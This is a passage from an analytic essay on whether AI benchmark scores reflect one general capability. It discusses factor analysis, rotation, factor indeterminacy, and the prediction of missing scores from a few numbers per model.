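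In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) asked whether the general factor is weakening as AI develops. He applied principal component analysis to scores on four benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and coding. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models from September 2024 onward, when companies began to release models that reason at length before answering. Krakauer attributes the fall to specialization.

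Four models are too few to establish that. Krakauer checked some of his other results by shuffling each benchmark's scores among the models, which destroys any real correlation. With seven models and these four benchmarks, the first component's share in the shuffled scores exceeded 64% about one time in twenty, and it would do so more often with four models. A comparison on five benchmarks, with seven models in each period, gives somewhat better evidence. The first component's share fell from 92% to 77%, and both figures are well above what shuffling produces, but the difference between them still depends on only fourteen models.

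Correlations also shrink when the models in a group are more alike, even if nothing else changes. Two benchmarks that each have a loading of 0.9 on the same factor correlate at 0.81. Among models whose values on that factor are spread only half as widely, they correlate at 0.52. A fall in the first component's share of the variance could therefore mean that companies had begun to specialize, or that the strongest models had become more equal.

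### Model size as a rival or a cause

All of these studies include models of very different sizes, and larger models tend to do better at most things. Kearns tried to remove the effect of size, using the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 kinds of puzzle, such as tracking shuffled objects and detecting sarcasm. The mean correlation between puzzles was 0.64. For each puzzle, he fitted a curve that predicts a model's score from its parameter count, the number of weights in the network, and subtracted the prediction. The remainder is how much better or worse a model did than is usual for its size. These remainders had a mean correlation of 0.48, and the correlations between a few pairs of puzzles became slightly negative. Parameter count therefore explains part of the positive manifold, but most of it remains.

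Kearns also ran an ordinary factor analysis with five factors. The largest accounted for 72% of the variance that the five explained together, and it had the highest loading on 15 of the 19 puzzles. He concludes that this factor and the general factor that Ilić and Gignac found are both proxies for model size. "Proxy" seems too strong, because parameter count accounted for only 47% of the variance in Kearns's factor and 29% in Ilić and Gignac's (a correlation of 0.54).

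Kearns's own proposal, the structured capabilities model, is a statistical model that explicitly includes size. An AI model's parameter count partly determines its capabilities, which partly determine its scores, and each score has its own error. The curve relating capability to score is S-shaped rather than straight, because scores can't go above 100% and rarely fall below the level of guessing. The result has three large factors instead of one dominant one, and they account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variance. Kearns associates them with simple counting and parsing, with reasoning and common sense, and with keeping track of several steps. He takes this as evidence that the general factor was an illusion due to size.

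His other results don't support that explanation. He fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but without parameter count, and its three main factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. The dominant factor had already split before he added size, so the curve must have caused the change. Adding size improved two indices that balance fit against complexity, but the new factors still rose with size, and the gain in predicting held-out puzzles was so small that it could be due to chance. The number of large capabilities in these models apparently depends on the shape of the curve the researcher assumes.

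A general capability might exist even if size did account for the entire positive manifold. Weightlifters who have trained for more hours tend to lift more in every exercise, and the exercises correlate less among lifters who have trained equally long. Strength is nonetheless real, and training improves the lifts by increasing it. Similarly, if size improves a model's scores by improving its general capability, then removing the effect of size also removes much of the variation in that capability.

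Ilić and Gignac cite an experiment in which the developers of the language model PaLM 2 trained it at four sizes, from 3.86 to 16.1 billion parameters. Performance rose with size, though not evenly across tests. A large network with random weights would only guess, so size must affect scores through what the network learns in training. According to a realist about general capability, the network acquires a single capability on which all the benchmark scores depend. But a larger network could instead have room for more separate facts and procedures, some useful for law and others for coding. Size would then be a common cause of many small capabilities, and benchmark scores would correlate without any general capability.

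If size affects scores only through a single capability, a benchmark with half the loading of another on that capability should also have half its correlation with size. If only size connects the benchmarks, their scores should hardly correlate among models of equal size. Kearns's figure of 0.48 is evidence against the second hypothesis, at least when size is measured by parameter count. It doesn't show that a capability explains the remaining correlation, because models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training text.

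Developers also make training choices that don't raise all scores together. Burnell and colleagues found that models with extra training in following instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) but lower on the language modeling factor (−0.50). Both figures are rough because they come from 29 models, but the correlations would not have opposite signs if models differed only on a single scale from weak to strong.

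### Positive correlations without a single cause

Psychologists have had the same argument about people for more than a century. According to *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g*, most of them agree that a general factor can describe the positive manifold, but they still debate what the factor means. Some have proposed a single cause, such as mental energy or mental speed, while others have explained the positive manifold without one.

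The oldest of these explanations is Godfrey Thomson's, from 1916. As *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* describes it, Thomson supposed that the mind contains many small elements, or "bonds", and that each test draws on a sample of them, with every bond equally likely to be drawn. Two tests will then usually share some bonds, which makes their scores correlate.

Suppose there are 100 elements, such as the rule for carrying a digit or the meaning of a legal term. Each model has each element with a probability of one half, independently of the others. A mathematics test uses 60 of the elements, a coding test 50 and a law test 40, all picked at random, and a model's score is the number of these elements that it has. On average, 30 of the 60 elements in the mathematics test are also in the coding test, because the coding test uses half of all elements. The correlation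 between two tests is the number of shared elements divided by the square root of the product of their totals:

- mathematics and coding: 30 / √(60 × 50) = 0.55
- mathematics and law: 24 / √(60 × 40) = 0.49
- coding and law: 20 / √(50 × 40) = 0.45

A researcher who sees only these correlations and calculates the loadings as before will get 0.77 for mathematics, 0.71 for coding and 0.63 for law. Further tests of the same kind would fit too, apart from small deviations due to the random picks. The factor accounts for half the variance, much as *g* does in people. Yet the example contains no general ability, and having one element doesn't make a model any more likely to have another. A model's value on the "general factor" roughly reflects how many of the 100 elements it has.

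If every test used the same share of the elements, the average correlation would equal that share. Thomson's account would therefore need each of Ilić and Gignac's tests to use about 73% of the elements. That share is large for tests of different subjects, but perhaps not absurd, since all of them require a model to read English and work out what a question means. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes the positive manifold in this account as essentially a measurement artifact, which would disappear if each test measured only its intended attribute. It adds that such tests appear impossible to develop.

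In AI, the elements might be facts and small procedures that models learn from their training text. Krakauer suggests that language models' scores may correlate because the models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. Overlap alone can't explain the correlation, because text that all the models were trained on doesn't make some better than others, but differences in the amount and quality of text can. A larger sample of the internet contains more pages about both law and chemistry, so a model trained on it will tend to do better in both subjects, even if nothing it learned about one helps with the other.

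Kovacs and Conway's 2016 process overlap theory is a newer version of the sampling idea. According to *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, the theory includes some processes that are specific to particular domains and others, called executive processes, that many domains require. In people, the executive processes include holding information in mind and ignoring distractions. A language model might similarly need to keep track of a long question and give its answer in the required format. A model that loses track halfway through will fail whether the question is about tax law or organic chemistry. Several such processes can together produce a general factor without being one ability. On views of this kind, according to *The Relationship between Theory of Mind and Intelligence*, the factor is merely a mathematical consequence of the processes.

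Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2006, called *mutualism*, in which abilities start out separate and help one another grow. For example, a child with a large vocabulary learns more from a science lesson, and the lesson adds new words. Suppose that mathematics and coding each have their own starting resources, which are uncorrelated across models and equally variable. Each ability's final level equals its own starting resources plus 0.3 times the other ability's final level. The final levels then correlate at 0.55, the same as in the Thomson example.

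In language models, one skill would help another during training. A model that has learned to follow the steps of a computer program may learn proofs more easily, and learning proofs may in turn help it with programs. Researchers can test this causal claim by training a model further on code and measuring its performance in mathematics. Thomson's account also allows some improvement, but only to the extent that the two subjects use the same elements.

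Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, which is a statistical regularity, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that explains why the tests correlate. Sampling, process overlap and mutualism all accept the regularity in some form and reject the single capacity. But they don't support instrumentalism about every capacity. Thomson's elements are as real as anything Spearman proposed, and they cause the scores, so someone who accepts his account can be a realist about carrying digits and an instrumentalist about general ability. The positive manifold does count against the common practice of reporting each benchmark as if it measured an ability unrelated to the rest. Correlations alone aren't enough to choose between the other options, because very different causes can produce the same correlations.

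### Whether released models form a population

Psychologists usually treat the people they test as a sample from a population, such as the adults of one country, and expect a second sample to give similar results. Kearns doubts that language models form a population in this sense. Companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, and the set of available models changes much faster than any human population. Krakauer describes the models as an "engineered trajectory", in which each is meant to improve on its predecessors, and companies train with the known benchmarks in mind.

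Selection of this kind can distort correlations. Suppose coding and law scores are unrelated across all the versions a company trains, but the company releases only those that average above 70% on the two. A released version that is weak at coding must then be strong at law, so the two scores would correlate negatively among released versions. The published studies found strong positive correlations despite any such selection, so the correlations among unreleased models might be even higher.

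Near-copies of the same model can also distort correlations. Hardy and colleagues note that many leaderboard entries are further-trained, merged or compressed versions of a few base models, and the family with the most entries will have the most influence on the loadings. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates in several steps. In the last step, they treated two models as too similar if they had the same number of parameters and names that differed by only a few letters. This test is crude, but they got very similar results with 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models, so duplicates are unlikely to be the source of the positive manifold in their data.

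Treating the models as a complete list rather than a sample avoids the question, and is enough for a firm that only wants to choose one of them. A realist usually wants to say something about models in general, including those nobody has built yet, so it matters why the existing ones are as they are. Most large developers want to sell an assistant that can do many kinds of work, and a richer company can buy more computing power, more text and more help from specialists in law, coding and chemistry alike. Budgets may therefore cause some of the correlation. If many developers began to sell models trained for a single profession, coding and law scores might stop correlating, even though every model on today's list would work exactly as before.

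## Why scores alone cannot single out one set of capabilities

Even if a few common factors cause benchmark scores, rather than Thomson's elements or mutualism, researchers can't identify those factors from the scores alone. Several sets of factors fit the same correlations equally well, and statisticians call moving from one set to another *rotation*. If a researcher settles on one set and knows every loading exactly, many different variables could still serve as each factor. This further problem is *factor indeterminacy*.

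### Rotation

In the factor equation x = Lf + e, L contains the loadings and f contains a model's values on the factors. Let R be any square table of numbers with one row and one column per factor, provided that a second table, R⁻¹, undoes its effect. Then

Lf = (LR)(R⁻¹f)

because R and R⁻¹ cancel. The right-hand side has new factors, R⁻¹f, and new loadings, LR, but it gives every model the same expected scores as before. More testing with the same benchmarks can't favor either side.

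In a simple example, two mathematics benchmarks each have loadings of 0.8 on "mathematics ability" and 0.4 on "coding ability", and two coding benchmarks each have loadings of 0.4 and 0.8. The two abilities are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 1. To find the correlation between two benchmarks, we multiply their loadings on each ability and add the products. The two mathematics benchmarks correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.80, as do the two coding benchmarks. A mathematics benchmark and a coding benchmark correlate at 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.64.

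Rotating the factors by 45 degrees produces two new factors. All four benchmarks load on the first at (0.8 + 0.4)/√2 = 0.85. On the second, the mathematics benchmarks load at (0.8 − 0.4)/√2 = 0.28 and the coding benchmarks at −0.28. A researcher would probably call these factors "general ability" and "a leaning toward mathematics". The correlations are still 0.85² + 0.28² = 0.80 and 0.85² − 0.28² = 0.64. A model one standard deviation above average in mathematics ability and average in coding ability has expected scores of 0.8 in mathematics and 0.4 in coding. In the new description it has 0.71 units of each factor, and its expected scores are the same.

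If the factors are allowed to correlate, even more solutions fit the scores. For example, the mathematics benchmarks could load only on mathematics ability and the coding benchmarks only on coding ability, with every loading at 0.89 and a correlation of 0.8 between the two abilities. This again gives correlations of 0.80 between benchmarks of the same kind and 0.64 between benchmarks of different kinds.

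Someone who only wants to predict scores on these four benchmarks can use any of the three descriptions, but the descriptions differ in what they imply about causes. Suppose a developer could raise a model's mathematics ability by one unit without changing its coding ability. Under the description with uncorrelated abilities, the model's coding scores would rise by 0.4. Under the one with correlated abilities, they wouldn't rise at all, because the coding benchmarks don't depend on mathematics ability. Under the third description, models have no separate mathematics ability to raise.

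Rotation therefore doesn't refute realism, since one of these descriptions may match what training produced in the models while the others don't. But a realist can't tell from the loadings which one does. Some conclusions from the scores hold under every rotation, including how many factors are needed to fit the correlations and that the factors together account for 80% of each benchmark's variance.

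### Rules for choosing a rotation

Researchers need at least K² constraints to determine K factors, as Cui and Xu (2026) explain in *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models*. Two factors need four constraints. Requiring the two factors to be uncorrelated and each have a standard deviation of 1 supplies three, which leaves the angle of rotation undetermined. *From Benchmarks to Skills* describes 60 models by eight uncorrelated "skills". Eight factors need 64 constraints, but the same requirements supply only 36, which leaves 28 angles undetermined.

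It isn't obvious that capabilities should be uncorrelated. The psychologist Louis Thurstone, whom Cui and Xu quote, wrote in 1947 that mental traits need not be uncorrelated any more than height and weight do. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reports that the factors Burnell and colleagues found in language models were correlated, with a correlation of 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning.

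Researchers usually choose the angles by a rule that favors "simple structure", in which each benchmark loads strongly on a few factors and hardly at all on the others. The best-known rule is *varimax*, which Henry Kaiser published in 1958. It keeps the factors uncorrelated and makes the squared loadings on each factor vary as much as possible across benchmarks. In the example above, the squared loadings on mathematics ability are 0.64, 0.64, 0.16 and 0.16. On general ability all four are 0.72, and on the leaning all four are 0.08, so they don't vary. Varimax therefore selects mathematics ability and coding ability. It would do so even if a general ability had produced the scores, because a factor on which every benchmark loads equally scores lowest under this rule.

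*Oblimin* allows correlated factors and reduces the overlap between their loadings. In the example, it produces the correlated abilities, where each benchmark loads on only one factor. *Quartimax* maximizes the sum of the loadings' fourth powers and produces "general ability and a leaning". So three standard rules produce three different sets of factors from the same correlations.

Researchers usually choose one of these rules because it makes the factors easier to name. *From Benchmarks to Skills* gives this reason, and doesn't claim that its eight skills are the uniquely correct ones. Convenience is a good reason for an instrumentalist, but it gives a realist no grounds for thinking that the resulting factors are the causes of the scores.

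One better defense is to use a theory to decide in advance that certain loadings are zero. For instance, a theory might imply that coding skill can't affect answers to questions about medieval history. Justifying the loadings then requires evidence for the theory. Another defense relies on how capabilities are distributed among models. Cui and Xu cite a 2023 result by Karl Rohe and Muzhe Zeng, who showed that varimax recovers the loadings under mild assumptions about this distribution. Suppose each model is a point on a plot whose axes are two uncorrelated abilities. If both abilities follow a bell curve, the points form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle. If most models are average in both abilities and a few are exceptional in one, the points form a cross whose arms show where the axes are.

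### Comparing families of models

Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, used the shape of such clouds to look for capabilities and for causal relations between them. Their data came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where many entries descend from the same few base models. A base model is one that a developer has trained on a large body of text and that others then train further. The researchers treated the descendants of each base model as a family and compared the families. The method depends on several assumptions:

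- Each benchmark score is a weighted sum of a few capabilities, with the same weights in every family.
- Capabilities influence one another without loops. The arrows of influence are the same in every family, but their strengths may differ.
- Each capability also has its own source of variation, which is independent of the other sources and doesn't follow a bell curve.
- The families differ enough for the comparison to be informative.

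Within each model family, independent component analysis, a standard technique, finds the sources from the shape of the distribution of benchmark scores. Comparing families helps to separate the influences between capabilities from the weights that connect capabilities to benchmarks.

Even if every assumption holds, the method identifies each capability only up to a mixture with those that come before it in the causal order. If general ability influences mathematics ability, then "mathematics ability" and "mathematics ability plus half of general ability" fit the scores equally well. Jin and colleagues picked the mixture that best matched a single benchmark. So they still needed a convention, although they were choosing from a narrower range of options than researchers who use varimax.

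They found three capabilities in four model families, two based on Llama models and two on Qwen2.5 models. General ability influenced instruction following, which influenced advanced mathematical reasoning. But the third factor is almost the same as a benchmark score, with a weight of 1.00 on the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark and no more than 0.04 on any of the other five benchmarks. Calling this factor "advanced mathematical reasoning" therefore needs the same justification as calling the MATH score that.

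The assumption of equal weights holds at best for some families. Jin and colleagues began with the eight most common base models and set three aside because their descendants' scores varied in different ways. They dropped a fourth because the causal model fit better without it. For the remaining four, the sources were close to independent (0.04 on a scale where 0 means fully independent). When they added two smaller base models, the instruction-following and mathematics factors kept their meaning, but the "general ability" factor became a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction following.

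Unlike varimax, this approach makes causal predictions that can fail. If instruction following improves mathematics, training a model to follow instructions should raise its MATH score. The team tried this with about 500 examples:

| Base model | Instruction following, before and after | MATH, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% → 50% | 23% → 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% → 55% | 29% → 32% |
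| Llama-3-8B | 12% → 50% | 5% → 5% |
| Gemma-2-9B (not one of the four) | 16% → 63% | 13% → 12% |

Jin and colleagues take these results and the scores of other instruction-trained models as support for the causal link. They had estimated a weaker link for Llama models than for Qwen models, but only the Qwen models improved at mathematics in this experiment. The researchers also suggest that a model may score higher on MATH because it follows the required answer format better. In that case, instruction following affects the MATH score without changing mathematical reasoning, so the third factor is misnamed.

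Other researchers have divided up much the same data differently. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) combines the old and new versions of the leaderboard and describes models by four skills: mathematics, instruction following, common-sense reasoning, and logical and linguistic reasoning. The two results don't contradict each other, since the older version adds more benchmarks, but the scores don't single out either list.

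### Factor indeterminacy

Suppose now that someone has settled the rotation and knows all the loadings. Take a single factor and three tests that each load on it at 0.5. For any one AI model, there are three equations:

x₁ = 0.5f + e₁, x₂ = 0.5f + e₂, x₃ = 0.5f + e₃

We know the three scores, but not f or the specific parts e₁, e₂ and e₃. If a model scores 1 on every test, f could be 2 and the specific parts 0, or f could be 0 and the specific parts 1. In general, p scores can't determine p + 1 unknowns. With m factors there are p + m unknowns, as Peeters (2026) shows in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*. Running the same tests again doesn't help, because the specific parts include features of a test, such as its answer format, that affect every run.

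The psychologist Louis Guttman worked out in 1955 how different the possible factors can be. One starts with the best estimate of the factor that a weighted sum of the scores can give. Let R² be the share of the factor's variance that this estimate accounts for. The remaining share, 1 − R², can come from anything unrelated to the scores, even coin tosses. For each AI model, one tosses a coin and adds a fixed amount to the estimate for heads or subtracts it for tails. If the amount is the right size, the new variable has the variance and the correlations with the tests that the factor model requires. One can then swap heads and tails to get another variable that fits just as well. The correlation between these two variables is R² − (1 − R²), or

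2R² − 1

and no two variables that fit can have a lower one. If all p tests have the same loading l,

R² = pl² / (1 + (p − 1)l²)

For three tests with loadings of 0.5, R² is 0.75/1.5 = 0.5, so the minimum correlation is 0. Two uncorrelated variables could therefore each be the factor. If a researcher had called the factor "spatial reasoning", a model's position on one variable would not help predict its position on the other. Both variables have the same loadings, so anyone who names factors by their loadings would give them the same name. Peeters concludes that loadings don't determine what a factor means.

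For twelve tests with loadings of 0.81, R² is 7.87/8.22 = 0.96 and the minimum correlation is about 0.92. The general factor that Ilić and Gignac found in twelve tests has similar values, so the problem is mild for a strong general factor. It is much worse for narrow capabilities, which usually have fewer tests and lower loadings. With loadings of 0.5, researchers would need about 69 tests to reach a minimum correlation of 0.92.

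The minimum correlation also depends on the choice of rotation. In the earlier example with four benchmarks, it is 0.87 for general ability but only 0.23 for the leaning toward mathematics. If the factors are instead uncorrelated mathematics and coding abilities, it is 0.55 for each. Peeters warns that factors at the top of a hierarchy are also likely to be poorly determined, because they rest on only a few factors below them. Suppose a general factor sits above four broad capabilities, such as reasoning and working memory, each with a loading of 0.8. Its minimum correlation is 0.75, even if the four capabilities are known exactly.

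### The dispute over indeterminacy

Peeters traces the problem to the mathematician Edwin Wilson's review of *The Abilities of Man*, the 1927 book in which Spearman set out his theory of general intelligence. Wilson pointed out that more than one variable could serve as *g*. In the 1930s, the mathematician Henry Piaggio showed how to construct such variables, and Guttman later extended the construction to several correlated factors. The psychologist Peter Schönemann revived the subject in the 1970s, after a quiet decade.

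In the 1980s, the statistician David Bartholomew argued that indeterminacy is just ordinary uncertainty. Before testing, an AI model's value on the factor could be anything in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. After the three tests with loadings of 0.5, the curve has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.5), or 0.71. On his view, an evaluator need only report this curve, not a single number. In 1996, the psychologist Michael Maraun rejected this view in a paper that drew sharply divided replies. He held that the important fact is that researchers can construct infinitely many variables that fit.

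Peeters agrees with Bartholomew that researchers should report the uncertainty, but denies that this solves the problem. The best estimate of the factor varies less than the factor should. It also correlates with the estimated specific parts of the scores, whereas in the factor model, the factor and the specific parts are uncorrelated. So the estimate can't be the factor, and infinitely many alternatives remain.

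Who is right seems to depend on how a word like "reasoning" gets its meaning. If it refers to something in the models that exists apart from the tests, at most one of the variables that fit is correct. Evaluators don't know which, and Bartholomew's curve describes their uncertainty well. If "reasoning" means "the common factor of these three tests", infinitely many variables fit the definition, and there is no correct one to be uncertain about. Indeterminacy is therefore a bigger problem for people who define a capability by factor analysis than for realists, who can say that the word already has a referent. But realists have to find that referent in some other way, and they can't estimate with much confidence how much of a narrow capability an individual model has. Instrumentalists can avoid the problem by using the best estimate, a definite weighted sum of scores, and making no claim about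 a factor behind it.

### What more tests can fix

Piaggio had already shown that the indeterminacy of *g* disappears as the number of tests grows without limit. Peeters proves this for several factors at once, provided that the number of factors stays finite, each factor keeps a fixed share of the tests, and the loadings don't shrink toward zero. All the variables that fit then converge on the best estimate. He concludes that factor analysis suits data with hundreds or thousands of variables better than the short questionnaires psychologists have traditionally used it for.

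AI researchers can get that many variables by analyzing individual questions instead of benchmark totals. With 500 questions that each load at only 0.3, the formula gives a minimum correlation of 0.96. However, 500 questions from one mathematics benchmark may also share a format and a style. The factor could then be a blend of mathematical ability and familiarity with that kind of question, even though the questions determine it precisely.

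The result also requires that all the new tests measure the same factor, and someone has to decide which tests do. Suppose two laboratories start from the same three tests of spatial reasoning. One keeps adding puzzles about rotating shapes, and the other adds questions about routes on a map. Each laboratory's collection will eventually determine a factor almost perfectly, and both factors will fit the original three tests. If those three tests each have a loading of 0.5, the two factors might still be uncorrelated. To choose between them, the laboratories need an idea of spatial reasoning that doesn't come from the scores.

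Peeters defends a view he calls "pragmatist-realist". Researchers may regard a factor as real if the factor model adequately describes how the data arose and recovers the factor successfully, even if no ordinary word describes it. The first condition is the harder one to meet. In Thomson's account, adding more tests would also give an increasingly precise value for each model, but that value would be a tally of elements, not an ability that produces the scores.

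### Capabilities that a set of benchmarks misses

Adding tests helps only with factors that affect scores on those tests. If no benchmark requires a certain capability, two models can have identical scores and differ in that capability by any amount. For instance, scores on benchmarks written entirely in English may provide no information about how well a model writes Welsh.

Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, estimates how many independent directions common benchmark sets cover. This measure, effective dimensionality, is the square of the number of benchmarks divided by the sum of the squares of all the entries in their correlation table, including each benchmark's correlation of 1 with itself. Ten uncorrelated benchmarks give 100/10 = 10, and ten perfectly correlated ones give 100/100 = 1. The four benchmarks in the rotation example give 16/9.84, or about 1.6.

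Wang found that twelve benchmarks from the two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard had an effective dimensionality of 2.1 among 295 models, and 4.8 among the better half of them. A more varied set of 31 benchmarks, which included coding, agent and image tasks, reached 7.1 among 49 leading models. These figures aren't counts of capabilities, since ten benchmarks that produced only random noise would have an effective dimensionality of 10 because their results would be unrelated. The higher figure for the better half is also partly to be expected, because correlations shrink among models that are more alike.

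Wang argues that the directions a set of benchmarks leaves out are a much larger problem than ordinary sampling error. Wang is right that adding questions to the existing benchmarks reduces sampling error but provides no information about the missing directions. Wang also calculates that the blind spot is 52 to 127 times as large as the sampling error. This figure is less informative, because it compares the largest difference between models that the scores could conceal with a typical sampling error. The actual differences might be far smaller.

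Wang also split the twelve benchmarks at random into two halves, 500 times. In 92% of the splits, the two halves had different top models, and on average almost three of the top five models changed. Hidden capabilities may not be the cause of these differences. The two leading models were less than a tenth of a standard deviation apart, so the quirks of a few benchmarks could easily change their order. But a buyer can't safely assume that the model in first place is the most capable one.

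Wang finds that seven of the twelve benchmarks are enough for 90% of what all twelve cover, which could save evaluators a good deal of work. But the calculation can't detect anything that all twelve miss.

Realists should expect models to have capabilities that nobody has tested for. An instrumentalist can describe the same situation by saying that a model would do well on a benchmark that nobody has written. Neither can treat a list of factors as a complete list of what models can do. To discover a missing capability, someone has to think of it or come across it in use, and then write a test that requires it.

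## What successful prediction from a few numbers shows

Researchers can check whether numbers they fitted to older tests predict how models do on a new one. If one or two numbers per model predict the new scores well, realists can argue that the numbers probably track something in the models that affects old and new tests alike, because otherwise the accuracy would be a remarkable coincidence. Many philosophers defend belief in electrons in much the same way, by pointing to how well theories about electrons predict experimental results.

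An instrumentalist can reply that prediction needs only stable correlations. Thomson's account, in which tests draw on many small independent elements, shows how. In the earlier example with 100 elements, the number of elements a model has would correlate at 0.71 with its score on any new test that used half of them. That number would be a useful predictor even though the models have no general ability. The realist is still partly right here, because the elements are real and cause the scores. A good forecast is therefore evidence that something stable connects the tests, which could be one capability, many small ones, or the habits of the companies that train the models.

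### One number per model

Yangjun Ruan and colleagues published an early study of such forecasts in 2024, under the name "observational scaling laws". According to *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026), Ruan's team reduced each model's scores on a fixed set of standard benchmarks to a few capability numbers. They then fitted a separate equation for each further skill they wanted to predict, and checked whether they could forecast stronger models' results from those of weaker ones. Under 5% of the scores in their data were missing.

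*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a single number per model and much patchier data, with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It applies the item response formula to whole benchmarks instead of questions, so each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a discrimination α. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a benchmark with D = 2 and α = 2, the formula gives GPT-4 a score of 31% and GPT-5 79%. The scale can include two models that never took the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

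The most interesting test used data from outside the table. The evaluator METR estimates models' "time horizons", which are how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted a line predicting the logarithm of the time horizon from capability, using about 60% of the models that had both, and tested it on the rest. They report an R² of 0.85, meaning capability accounted for 85% of the variance. The median R² for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 0.62.

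Realists have this kind of success in mind. However, an average of many imperfect measurements usually predicts better than a single one, whatever they measure. Capability and time horizons have both risen over the years, so anything else that grew steadily over the same period would correlate with time horizons too.

Ho and colleagues don't believe that one number fully describes a model, and they chose the formula for its simplicity. They also point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the results. That is awkward for a realist who thinks C measures something in the model, since splitting a benchmark can change C without changing the model.

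Epoch AI, a research group, publishes an updated version of the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch describes the index in realist-sounding terms, comparing it to an IQ test and saying it is meant to capture a broad underlying capability that is useful for many tasks. Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, so a model can score 160 on the mathematics index and 155 on the general one.

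In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham looked for what the single number leaves out. He applied principal component analysis to the scores behind the index, after filling in missing scores with estimates from similar cases. The first component captured about half the variance, and all its weights were positive. The second was only borderline significant. It had positive weights for tasks in which a model operates a computer or works through many steps, and negative weights for tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that ranked highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so he called it "Claudiness".

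Burnham then asked why one dimension captures so much, and described two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can improve models only by raising it. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each has to be improved separately, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. He takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic worked hard on coding agents and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result.

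### Predicting missing scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos, who work at Microsoft, tested prediction on a larger scale with a method they call BenchPress. They collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Most models have never taken most benchmarks, so only 2,604 of the 11,172 cells in the table, or 23.3%, contain a score. BenchPress fills in the others as follows:

1. It converts each percentage s to log(s / (100 − s)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100. A rise from 90% to 99% then counts for slightly more than a rise from 50% to 90%.
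2. It rescales each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. It starts each prediction from the model's average and the benchmark's average.
4. It adds a correction. Each model has two numbers, each benchmark has two numbers, and the correction is the sum of the two products. The computer holds the benchmarks' numbers fixed while it finds the best ones for the models, then does the reverse, and repeats this until the numbers settle. A penalty keeps them small.
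5. It converts the result back to a percentage.

The researchers say that two numbers largely determine a model's scores. BenchPress itself uses three numbers per model, the model's average and the two in the correction. The claim about two numbers comes from a simpler method without separate averages, which predicted hidden scores best with two factors. The researchers also examined parts of the table with no gaps, where two components always explained over 90% of the variance. But these parts are small. The one with 13 benchmarks contains only six models, whose differences can have at most five components.

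Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid a random half of each model's known scores, predicted them from all the remaining scores, and repeated this many times. The median error was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 points for guessing each benchmark's average. The result is impressive because running the same benchmark with different testing software can move a score by more than 5 points. The researchers also adapted Ruan's method to their table, where its median error was 5.9 points. They say Ruan's method is still better for predicting a much stronger model's scores from those of weaker models alone.

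Methods without any factors did about as well as BenchPress, though. One of them picks the benchmarks that correlate most strongly with the target, fits a separate line from each, and averages the predictions. Its median error was about 4.7 points, although it made no prediction for about a sixth of the hidden scores. The language model GPT-5.5 also reached 4.7 points when the researchers showed it the scores of five similar models with all the names removed. This supports the instrumentalist's reply, because if pairwise correlations or a comparison with similar models can predict scores about as well, the accuracy of BenchPress is hardly evidence for its two factors in particular.

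The second factor also seems to depend on the choice of benchmarks. In both Burnham's analysis and BenchPress, Claude models cluster at one end of this factor and some hard mathematics benchmarks lie toward the other. But agent tasks are at the Claude end in Burnham's analysis, while several of them, including benchmarks of web search, are at the mathematics end in BenchPress. A realist about the second factor would have to say which analysis found the real factor.

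A harder test is to predict the scores of models that came out later. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose 27 models from the period between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1 and predicted each model's scores using only older models' scores and a few of its own. The typical model's median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. But these figures count the known scores as predictions with zero error. If a model has 21 published scores and ten are known, the median of all 21 errors is the smallest of the 11 real ones. The 2.6-point figure therefore greatly understates the method's error, and the 4.8-point figure understates it somewhat. The same problem affects the claim that five well-chosen benchmarks predict the rest to within 3.9 points, and the researchers chose those five using the same data they then predicted.

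### Two tests of economic benchmarks

If a general capability explains most scores, benchmarks of paid professional work may measure nothing beyond it. Zhu (2026) tested this in two ways in *One Capability or Many?* and got results that seem to conflict. The data come from a public leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, which tests every model itself in the same way. Zhu used the 96 entries that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. An entry is a model at a particular setting, such as a level of reasoning effort, so some models appear more than once. Four of the benchmarks are "economic": GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench (work at a computer's command line), and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking (handling requests with tools). Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before collecting the data.

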